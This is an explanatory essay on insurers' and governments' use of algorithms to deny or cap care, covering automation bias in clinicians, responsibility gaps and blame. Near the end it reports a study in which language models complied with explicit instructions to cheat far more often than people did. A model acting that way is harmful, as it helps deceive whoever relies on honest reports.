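Internal Cigna spreadsheets that ProPublica and the Capitol Forum examined list an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a figure Cigna disputes in court. At that rate, the 300,000 claims refused through PxDx in two months would have taken about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 claims took ten seconds, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

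ProPublica found that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. If that doctor had spent 160 hours on those claims and done nothing else, each would have received less than ten seconds, which is enough time to compare two codes but not to read a patient's notes.

Cigna's reply implies that comparing the codes is enough. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, and it called the California lawsuit "highly questionable". If the only question is whether a diagnosis is on a list, the doctor doesn't need the patient's file, but the software has already checked the list, so the doctor adds only a signature. Cigna also described the refused care as "not medically necessary", which is a judgement about a patient.

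### The 1% target

naviHealth's staff spent longer on each patient, but they may have had less freedom. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT reported that naviHealth had told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected, and had then narrowed the target to 1%. Managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal, according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database. One former case manager said naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

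Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes this as an overall target, which suggests that a short stay could offset a long one. Suppose a manager has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. A 3% margin allows about ten extra days, and a 1% margin allows about three and a half. If one patient needs ten more days than predicted, the manager can meet the 1% target only if other patients leave earlier than predicted.

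Some patients recover early, so long and short stays might balance over thousands of patients, but they won't reliably balance over 20. If individual stays typically differ from the prediction by six days, the average for 20 patients will typically be off by about 1.3 days ($6/\sqrt{20}$), or 8%, even when the tool is right on average. A manager held to 1% would often miss the target by chance.

UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. According to The Hospitalist, a naviHealth spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company did not use it to make coverage determinations. Case managers can't issue denials, so the spokesperson's statement could be true even if the targets were strict. But a manager who gets into trouble over long stays has a reason to send cases to a doctor sooner.

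Physician reviewers were supposed to be the safeguard. But they deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time, according to *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024). A naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction when asserting that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria, STAT reported in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. This happened before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. The director may also have cited the prediction without relying on it.

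### What wrong advice does to doctors

A doctor with plenty of time and no target to meet may still follow bad advice from an AI system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers measure it by giving some clinicians deliberately wrong advice and comparing their answers with those of clinicians who got good advice or none.

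*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a language model. The advice was sound for one group but contained errors in three cases for the other. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, but it shows that trained doctors can still be misled by faulty advice.

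A doctor who is shown why the software reached its answer may still not notice that the reason is a bad one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays, and were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With an explanation, the biased advice still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, and many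 clinicians evidently didn't recognise that these were irrelevant.

Warnings have a poor record too. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias in experts or novices. Much of that research concerned aviation and industrial control rooms. Accountability looks more promising. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors on simulated flight tasks when they were answerable for their accuracy or overall performance. By contrast, naviHealth's reported targets made staff answerable for agreeing with the prediction.

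Time pressure may worsen the mistakes reviewers make when AI advice is wrong. For *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct initial estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to push their estimates further off.

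These experiments only partly apply to coverage review. The doctors were looking for a diagnosis the researchers already knew, whereas two honest reviewers can disagree about whether care is medically necessary. A coverage reviewer also works for a company that may save money if the reviewer accepts the software's recommendation against coverage, never meets the patient, and rarely hears about a mistake unless somebody appeals. These differences could make reviewers defer to the software more than the doctors did. But reviewers also have written criteria to check against the record, which might make an unsupported recommendation easier to spot.

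Reviewers might also defer just as much to a colleague. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A recent national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits may have made them warier, but two earlier experiments with members of the public had the same result. If coverage reviewers behave similarly, replacing the software with a nurse's recommendation would not make the doctor's review any more independent.

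### Can a weak safeguard be worse than none?

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. An agency can still cite the human reviewer to justify an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend, which makes a flawed system look legitimate and gives the agency less reason to fix it.

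Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. An insurer following the same approach would have to test whether its doctors catch wrong recommendations before it could cite their signatures as a safeguard.

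The best reply is that testing a system beforehand can't replace someone who looks at the individual patient. A formula that performs well across 20,000 people may leave out the fact that matters most for one woman, for example that the husband who lifts her out of bed has just gone into hospital himself. A reviewer who catches only some of these cases still helps the people in them. That is a good reason to keep the reviewer, but not to assume that the review works, so Green's demand for evidence still applies.

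### The Australian tool that assessors can't overrule

Australia's government took away most of the reviewer's power in its Support at Home programme, which funds care for older people who want to stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and an algorithm assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding. The health department says this process is rule-based and not AI, according to HelloCare (2025). The department's guidance in May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the result. But a Senate hearing was told that the government had decided to remove that power about a year earlier, before the 2024–25 budget (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*). The change took effect on 1 November 2025.

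The ban has exceptions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) lets assessors override the tool to recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a move to residential care. They are not allowed to change someone's ongoing funding level at home, or to grant ongoing help to someone the tool has found ineligible. The software still has a button that can change the funding level, but the guide tells assessors not to use it for that, and tells the officials who approve assessments to reject any result changed this way.

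Officials also planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with assessment organisations when managing their contracts, according to talking points in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Monitoring can show whether reviewers use their judgement, but its purpose here was to stop them from doing so.

Officials based the ban on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each level. Senator Paul Scarr objected in March 2026 that the section makes "no reference whatsoever to overriding assessments" (Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*). The objection is weak if the criteria already determine a single level for each person, because the assessor has no other level to choose. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also concluded that the law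 gives assessors no authority to substitute their own decision.

The case for the ban is that funding is limited and the department wants people with similar needs to get the same amount, whoever assesses them. Extra money for one applicant can also mean a longer wait for another. This is a serious argument, but it works only if the algorithm measures need well.

The evidence for that is thin. In its talking points, the department stressed that it had built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry had reviewed those data, but mainly for a classification that would operate "alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". Taylor Fry said that whether to keep a human decision-maker was an important consideration, but that its review did not cover whether the system was good enough to do without one. The Ombudsman later pointed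 out that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

People who disagree with a result can ask the department to reconsider it. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 such requests in about the first seven months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Of the 606 requests the department had finalised by early June, it upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 applicants withdrew and 102 had no legal standing. The published categories don't account for the other 65. Of the 224 decisions the department either upheld or changed, 59% were changed or set aside. As with insurers' overturn rates, this figure can't be applied to people who never asked for a reconsideration.

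Political pressure has so far produced ways around the ban. The government let assessors reopen an assessment and change their answers, which critics called a "workaround" (The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*). This helps when an answer was wrong, but when the answers were right and the result was absurd, it tempts a conscientious assessor to change true answers until the algorithm produces a sensible level. A later escalation route for complex cases also left the final classification to the algorithm.

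On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party opposed it. The bill would let assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Allowing only upward corrections would protect applicants, but it would also raise spending or lengthen the queue. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would devise its own form of oversight instead (Egan 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

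On 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended a law allowing officials to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody yet knows how often the tool is wrong. In November, a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026).

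As of early December 2026, the ban is still in place. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest person, even if they had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputations of the system and its designers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Automation had left the pilots with little practice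 at flying by hand in such conditions, and they then had to take over in an emergency.

Australia's aged care assessors are in a similar position. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that when the press reported "cruel" results, the health department blamed the assessors for wrong classifications that it forbids them to correct. Aged Care Minister Rae told Parliament in February that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on assessors documenting their advice" (HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026)).

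Assessors may deserve some of that blame, since one who records that a man can shower alone when he can't has caused the wrong result. But a departmental official noted in October 2025 that the rules did not include the equations for "compounding factors", the final part of the calculation. The department did not publish information about the algorithm until October 2026. Before then, even an assessor who answered every question correctly could not predict the result or explain it to the person whose funding depended on it.

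Cigna's doctors fit the idea less well. They hold medical licences and could have refused to sign denials for patients whose files they hadn't opened, though refusing might have hurt their careers. Even so, blaming only the doctor who signed 60,000 denials would overlook the managers who built a process that let one person sign so many.

### How to test whether a review is real

In *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), published before the aged care investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman argued that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. An outside auditor can test whether they check them properly.

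| What the reviewer needs | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Compare how long reviewers kept a sample of files open with how long independent doctors need for the same files |
| The full record | Check the access logs to see whether the reviewer opened the notes or only codes and highlighted passages |
| Relevant expertise | Check whether the reviewer has treated patients with the condition in question |
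| Authority to depart from the software | Ask whether the reviewer's decision takes effect without the software's agreement |
| No penalty for departing | Examine targets, bonuses, evaluations and dismissals, and compare staff who often override with those who rarely do |
| Monitored overrides | Publish how often reviewers depart from recommendations, in each direction and for each type of care |

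A reviewer's authority to overrule the software matters most, because without it even an expert with unlimited time and the complete file can't help the patient. An organization can easily grant that authority on paper and then set a target that discourages reviewers from using it.

Override rates need careful reading. Let $e$ be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, $d$ the share of those that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reverse. The override rate is then

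$$R = ed + (1-e)f$$

Suppose reviewers override 2% of recommendations and never reverse a correct one, so $f$ is zero. The software might be wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers catch every mistake, or it might be wrong 20% of the time and they catch one mistake in ten. The override rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, 18% of all recommendations are mistakes that get through.

An auditor can tell these apart by planting test cases, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. The auditor could take 100 old files in which independent doctors agreed that the patient qualified for care, attach a recommendation to deny, and mix them into the reviewers' usual work, intercepting the decisions before any letters go out. If the reviewers approve care in 90 of them, $d$ is about 90%. If they approve it in only ten, their signatures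 provide little protection. The auditor should also plant some correct denials, because otherwise reviewers could pass by approving everything. The payer should not help choose the files, since it could pick easy ones.

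## Who is morally responsible?

Suppose that Margaret, who is 81, enters a nursing home after a hip operation. Her insurer's software predicts that she will need 17 days of nursing care. Her own doctor advises 28, because she needs daily physiotherapy and can't travel to it from a third-floor flat without a lift. A clinician who works for the insurer signs a denial, and coverage ends after day 17. Margaret can't afford the $400 a day herself, so she goes home, where she falls on the stairs. An independent reviewer later finds that she qualified for coverage until day 26, so the insurer owed her nine more days, worth $3,600. (The doctor was wrong too, but only by two days.)

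Other people had influenced the decision before Margaret needed care. A vendor built the model from records of past stays and earns a share of what the insurer saves. The insurer's managers set a target of cutting nursing home days by a tenth. A regulator allowed the plan onto the market and pays it a fixed sum for each member.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it gained from the denial | What it owed Margaret |
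|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her doctor | Her condition and where she lived | The advice and the medical record | Nothing | Sound advice and a complete record |
| Clinician | Whatever was in the file, if she opened it | Whether to sign | Good standing with her managers | Her own judgement of the evidence |
| Vendor | How far off the predictions tend to be | The model's design, and what it told the insurer about errors | A share of the savings | Careful testing and honesty about errors |
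| Insurer | Its savings target, and how often patients won appeals | The target, the staff, the use of the model and the money | $4,400 before the vendor's share, compared with following the doctor's advice | The nine days, and an explanation |
| Regulator | The plan's total denials, but nothing about Margaret's | The plan's rules and payments | Possibly lower spending in later years | Enforcement of the coverage it had promised |

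The table has no row for the model because software can't owe anyone a duty. Some philosophers think that when a machine like this causes harm, there may be no one responsible for it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made this argument about machines that learn. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar one about autonomous weapons. Combined and applied to Margaret, the argument goes like this:

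1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody who built or used the model could predict or control the estimate it produced for Margaret.
3. So no person is responsible for that estimate or for the harm that followed from it.
4. The model isn't responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible, although somebody would have been if a person had made the same estimate.

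Matthias bases the second step on how learning software works. A programmer who writes every instruction can find a mistake and explain it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, and some systems keep changing while people use them. In one of his examples, a lift that learns a building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, so Matthias thinks holding it responsible would be unjust.

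Sparrow defends the fourth step. He argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way we find morally compelling, and that no existing machine can suffer like that. He says a responsibility gap would matter because the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted. Margaret's family could reasonably want the same.

### Why Margaret's case leaves no gap

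Sparrow's argument applies only to weapons that choose their own targets for their own reasons. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. A model that estimates a patient's length of stay is much more like the shell. If the model doesn't change once the insurer starts using it, the vendor can test it beforehand on thousands of past patients.

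Matthias expected responsibility gaps where no expert could check the machine, as with software used in remote areas to look for lung cancer. If every machine could have a human expert to check it, he wrote, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". But Margaret's own doctor had examined her, and her insurer employed a second clinician to check the case. Matthias also thought society couldn't do without learning machines, but nurses were estimating recoveries long before insurers bought software to do it.

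The third step also doesn't follow from the first two, because people can control a risk without controlling each result. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, supports this with a definition of control. You control an outcome if you could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if you gave it and would not occur if you didn't. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone may not control which people it bombs, but does control whether anyone faces the risk of a wrongful bombing. Himmelreich argues that this is enough to help make the commander responsible.

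Suppose the insurer uses its model on 1,000 patients, and each has a one in ten chance of losing coverage too early. Nobody can say beforehand which patients will lose it. But if the mistakes are independent, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 ($\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}$), so the total will fall between 81 and 119 about 19 times in 20. Statistics of this kind don't guarantee that the machine will work correctly in a given case, which is why Matthias dismissed them. But an insurer that knows it will wrongly cut off about 100 people can't plead ignorance when Margaret is one of them.

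Himmelreich's definition needs some care here, because staff would also make mistakes without the model. If they would have wrongly cut off 60 of the 1,000 patients, switching on the model adds 40. The insurer controls those 40 through its choice of software, and it is responsible for the other 60 as the employer of the staff who made the mistakes.

Negligence is a simpler ground for blame, and Sparrow allows for it. He thinks that designers are responsible for harm caused by their carelessness, but that if they disclose a weapon's limits, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. If Margaret's insurer never compared the model's predictions with how long patients took to recover, it was negligent, even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

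In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then we were wrong to demand that someone be responsible. Either way, there is no gap. The first half of the argument fits Margaret's case well, but the second is less satisfying, since a patient who has lost something can want an explanation and some help even when she has nobody to blame. Königs (2022) also challenges the pessimists, but argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that even where gaps occur, we need not worry much about them.

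Some duties don't depend on control. Even if nobody was at fault for the software's failure, the insurer still owes Margaret an explanation and the nine days it promised. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats demanding answers as a way to find out who is responsible, and suggests that what we can demand of people depends largely on their social roles.

Nobody may be to blame for a harm, even so, if the insurer tested the model thoroughly and set no target, and the clinician read the whole file but made an honest mistake about a borderline patient. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because the radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He says that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society shares the cost. Doctors also make blameless mistakes without software, and few people think morality is missing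 something as a result.

### The problem of many hands

A more serious difficulty is that everyone involved has an excuse that is partly true. The vendor only supplied an estimate, the managers never saw Margaret's file, the clinician followed the procedure she was given, and the regulator doesn't review individual stays. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that because so many officials contribute to what a government does, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He was dissatisfied with automatically blaming whoever is at the top, and with blaming only the organisation as a whole. He wanted to ask what each person had contributed, and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

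According to *Find the Gap*, organisations make this worse by how they divide up the work around autonomous systems, because the people involved are rarely in roles where they must answer to those they might harm. For example, the clinician who signed Margaret's denial will probably never meet her.

People who share responsibility for a harm can each be fully to blame for it. If two night nurses both ignore an alarm because each expects the other to answer it, each is fully to blame for ignoring it. Kiener (2025) therefore thinks that the trouble with AI is "responsibility abundance", where many people are responsible for the same harm. Compensation, however, is a fixed sum that can be divided, so if the insurer pays Margaret the $3,600, the vendor doesn't have to pay it again.

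Harm also becomes more likely when people treat their duty as diluted. Suppose four people independently check each denial, and each catches half of the wrong ones when working carefully. About 6% of the mistakes then get past all four ($0.5^4$). If each relies on the others and so catches one in ten, about 66% get through ($0.9^4$). Margaret would be safer with one careful checker, who would miss half. So each person has a duty to check as though nobody else will, and whoever designs the process has a duty to find out whether people are checking this way.

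Much of what looks like a gap may just be ignorance on the part of outsiders. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the idea into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", and the first label suits a good deal of automated coverage review. Margaret can't tell whether the clinician opened her file or what the managers told the staff. Somebody is responsible for those things whether or not she ever finds out, and an order to disclose the records could identify them. (The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth had to go to court for that kind of evidence.)

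The parties can also settle some of this in advance. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* considers a radiologist who defers to software whose reasoning nobody can check, and suggests that the people involved take on the responsibility together. Margaret's insurer and its vendor could write into their contract who explains a wrong denial and who pays for it. This would be fairer than deciding after she falls, as long as they don't assign all the responsibility to the clinician.

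### Can a company be to blame?

Thompson worried that blaming an organisation lets its members escape blame. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some organisations are still responsible in their own right. They argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and weigh the reasons on each side, and has the control needed to act on its judgement. An insurer meets all three conditions, because it has committees that compare policies, lawyers who know what it owes, and the power to change a target.

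A company's decision can also differ from what most of its managers would have chosen, as List and Pettit show with voting puzzles like this one. Margaret's insurer has agreed to use the model only if it is accurate enough and staff are free to overrule it. Three managers vote.

| | Accurate enough? | Staff free to overrule it? | Use the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
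| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on each condition and follows the results, it will use the model, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. Each manager may have voted honestly and sensibly. The company is still at fault if it never notices that its voting method has overridden the judgement of most of its managers. It can be held accountable for the result even if we excuse all three.

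Sparrow excuses machines because they can't suffer, which is awkward for this view because companies can't suffer either. But a company can do most of what we want from someone we blame. Through its staff, it can understand the complaint, explain itself, pay the patient and stop doing what it did. Software can do none of this on its own account. The worry that blaming companies lets individuals off is reasonable, but we can blame both. If a manager sets a target knowing that staff can meet it only by cutting off people who still qualify, he is personally to blame, and so is the company that promoted him for it.

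### Tragic choices and the case for a gap

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt described how societies decide who gets something scarce when going without it can mean death. A society has to decide how much to provide, and then who receives it. People find both decisions hard to face, so societies disguise them. They treat a shortage as natural when they could have paid for more, and they leave the choice of recipients to markets, lotteries, or bodies like juries that don't have to give reasons. Every method sacrifices something people care about, and when they notice, the society tends to switch to another.

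In the 1960s, a committee of local citizens in Seattle chose which patients would get kidney dialysis, partly by judging their worth to the community. Critics were appalled. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to nearly everyone with kidney failure, so no one had to choose among dialysis patients anymore, but this left less money for other things.

Danaher thinks that machines could offer a better way of coping with tragic choices. He defines these as choices in which moral obligations conflict and we can't satisfy or reconcile them all, so whatever we do leaves something to regret. People can pretend that there is no conflict, make the choice themselves and bear the guilt, or hand it to somebody else. Handing it over only moves the burden, as when Facebook's content moderators spare the rest of us from seeing horrible material by looking at it themselves. A machine wouldn't feel distress.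 But Danaher argues that we get this benefit only if we don't then look for a human to blame, so in these cases we should welcome the responsibility gap.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would disagree. In an example Danaher adapts from him, hospital managers let a machine divide their budget among treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, so it is hard to see why using a machine should excuse them. Danaher replies that it can be right to delegate a decision even if the result is regrettable, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. He also thinks we blame people too readily for tragic choices.

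When two patients need the same liver, Danaher is right that nobody should torment the surgeon whose patient doesn't get it. But sparing the surgeon doesn't require a responsibility gap, because a surgeon who follows a fair rule is justified and so isn't to blame in the first place. The people who wrote the rule should still have to answer for it. NHS Blood and Transplant owes patients its reasons for counting only five years of survival, even if no rule could have saved everyone.

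Danaher also suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better than one that makes its trade-offs explicit, because explicit trade-offs are harder to live with. Opacity might comfort the people who run the system, but it would have been bad for young liver patients. Researchers could show how the score treated those patients only because they could calculate it.

Whether Margaret needs 17 days or 28 is a factual question about her condition, not a tragic choice. Danaher borrows the relevant distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If you believe that you married on a Friday and the calendar shows that it was a Saturday, you drop the first belief and nothing of it remains. If you owe help to two people and can help only one, your obligation to the other remains after you choose. The surgeon with one liver is in the second position. The disagreement about Margaret is of the first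 kind. A physiotherapist who watches her try to climb the stairs could largely settle it, so the insurer needs better evidence of that sort rather than a machine to spare it from moral anguish.

The insurer's money is limited too, but it should have set limits before it sold her the coverage. Calling the refusal a medical finding disguises it in the way Calabresi and Bobbitt described.

Danaher's own conditions exclude Margaret's case as well. He doesn't claim that gaps are always good, and he recognises that companies could use machines to obscure what they have done. He says people should ask in public whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. He also suggests that insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harms without anyone being liable. Such a fund makes sense for harms that a careful system couldn't have avoided, but if it also paid for Margaret's nine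 days, it would be paying what the insurer owes.

### How delegation changes conduct and blame

Delegating a task to a machine can change how people behave as well as obscure who was responsible, so better record-keeping may not be enough of a remedy. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one cent per point for the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

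| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, participants had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a two. With the dial, they only had to express an interest in profit. The 15% figure makes them look slightly worse than they were, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy counted as partly cheating. But the pattern also held when the researchers measured how much the reports were inflated.

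At most 60 cents was at stake and nobody was ill, but the dial closely resembles CVS's choice between "Maximize savings" and "Maximize auto-approvals". Choosing a setting like that isn't dishonest in itself. But a manager who would never tell a nurse to deny Margaret nine days she was owed might find it easy to choose a setting or target that leads to the same denial.

Köbis and colleagues also gave people and language models written instructions to cheat as much as possible. People complied only about 25 to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the models complied about 60 to 95% of the time, depending on the task. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. A model that only predicts lengths of stay can't refuse anything, so an insurer that replaces care coordinators with software loses people who might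 have refused.

These results don't show that delegating to machines is worse than delegating to people. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans in the die-roll task, and only slightly more in a task about declaring taxable income. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar effect with human agents. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who could choose an agent to share money for them tended to pick the one who gave away least. In the paper's own study, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative when a group had to avert a shared loss. The goal people give a machine seems to matter more than the fact that it is a machine, and an insurer could just as well set its system to minimize wrongful denials.

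Delegating decisions to machines also affects how people assign blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers. Many were willing to blame the machine itself, and they partly excused the humans involved.

The medical experiments mostly test how people judge doctors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge a fictional doctor who harmed a patient after receiving AI advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. In a later experiment led by Michael Bernstein, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed if an AI had spotted it than if there had been no AI. If people judge coverage reviewers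 in the same way, a reviewer who wants to avoid criticism will follow the software, even when the patient's file supports a different decision.

These experiments don't establish who deserves blame. The participants gave opinions about short stories, and people judge based on what they happen to know. Someone who hears only that a clinician signed Margaret's denial will probably blame the clinician, but may reconsider after hearing about the savings target. Danaher cites psychological research suggesting that we tend to overestimate how much control other people have. The experiments can help predict who will be blamed, and a company could use them to shift blame onto someone else.

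### Who should answer first?

Several people may be to blame for what happened to Margaret, but she needs to know whom to approach. The party with primary responsibility should explain the decision, correct it and change the process, even if others were also at fault.

The case for holding the clinician primarily responsible is that she had the last chance to prevent the harm and was the only one of the insurer's people trained to judge Margaret's needs. If she signed without opening the file, she did something seriously wrong, and pressure from her managers is only a partial excuse. But she couldn't change the target or the model, and if she had resigned, the insurer would have hired somebody else. Making her primarily responsible would turn her into a moral crumple zone and leave the next patient in the same danger.

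The vendor probably knows more about the model's errors than anyone. Suppose it knew that the model's predictions were too low because insurers had cut short some of the stays in the data. If it hid this, it deceived the insurer and bears much of the blame. If it disclosed the problem and the insurer used the model anyway, the insurer is responsible under Sparrow's principle about disclosed limits. Vendors that effectively make the decisions themselves, as in the WISeR pilot, have much less of an excuse, especially when they earn more by refusing care. When the vendor and the insurer belong to the same corporate group, as naviHealth and UnitedHealthcare do, the group can hardly escape blame by pointing to the vendor.

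A public authority may have created the problem by promising more care than it pays for. If Margaret's plan receives $1,000 a month for each member and the covered care costs $1,050 even when the plan is well run, someone will go without care, and the authority that set the payment is primarily responsible. It would be dishonest of the authority to leave the insurer to refuse the care. But if the payment is sufficient and the insurer denied care to increase its profit, the authority is at fault for failing to check, since only it can compare thousands of denials across companies, though it is less at fault than the insurer.

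For refusals of covered care, the strongest case is against the payer. It made the promise, chose the vendor, set the target, employed the clinician and kept the money. It can also restore Margaret's coverage tomorrow, which neither the vendor nor the clinician can do alone. The main counterargument is that the payer relied on experts in good faith. Sometimes that will be true, and the payer might then deserve no blame, but it would still have to pay for the nine days and find out what went wrong.

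The public authority should be held responsible first when it both pays for care and writes the rules, as Australia's government does for home care. That government forbids assessors to correct the algorithm's results, so nobody else can fix an absurd one.

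## What do laws require of automated care decisions?

American regulators generally hold the insurer, not the vendor, responsible when an insurer's software leads to a wrongful denial. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to Medicare Advantage plans, allows them to use software to assist with coverage decisions but makes each plan responsible for ensuring that the software follows the rules. American rules depend mostly on who insures the patient, while European rules depend more on what the software is for.

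### A prediction can't end a nursing stay

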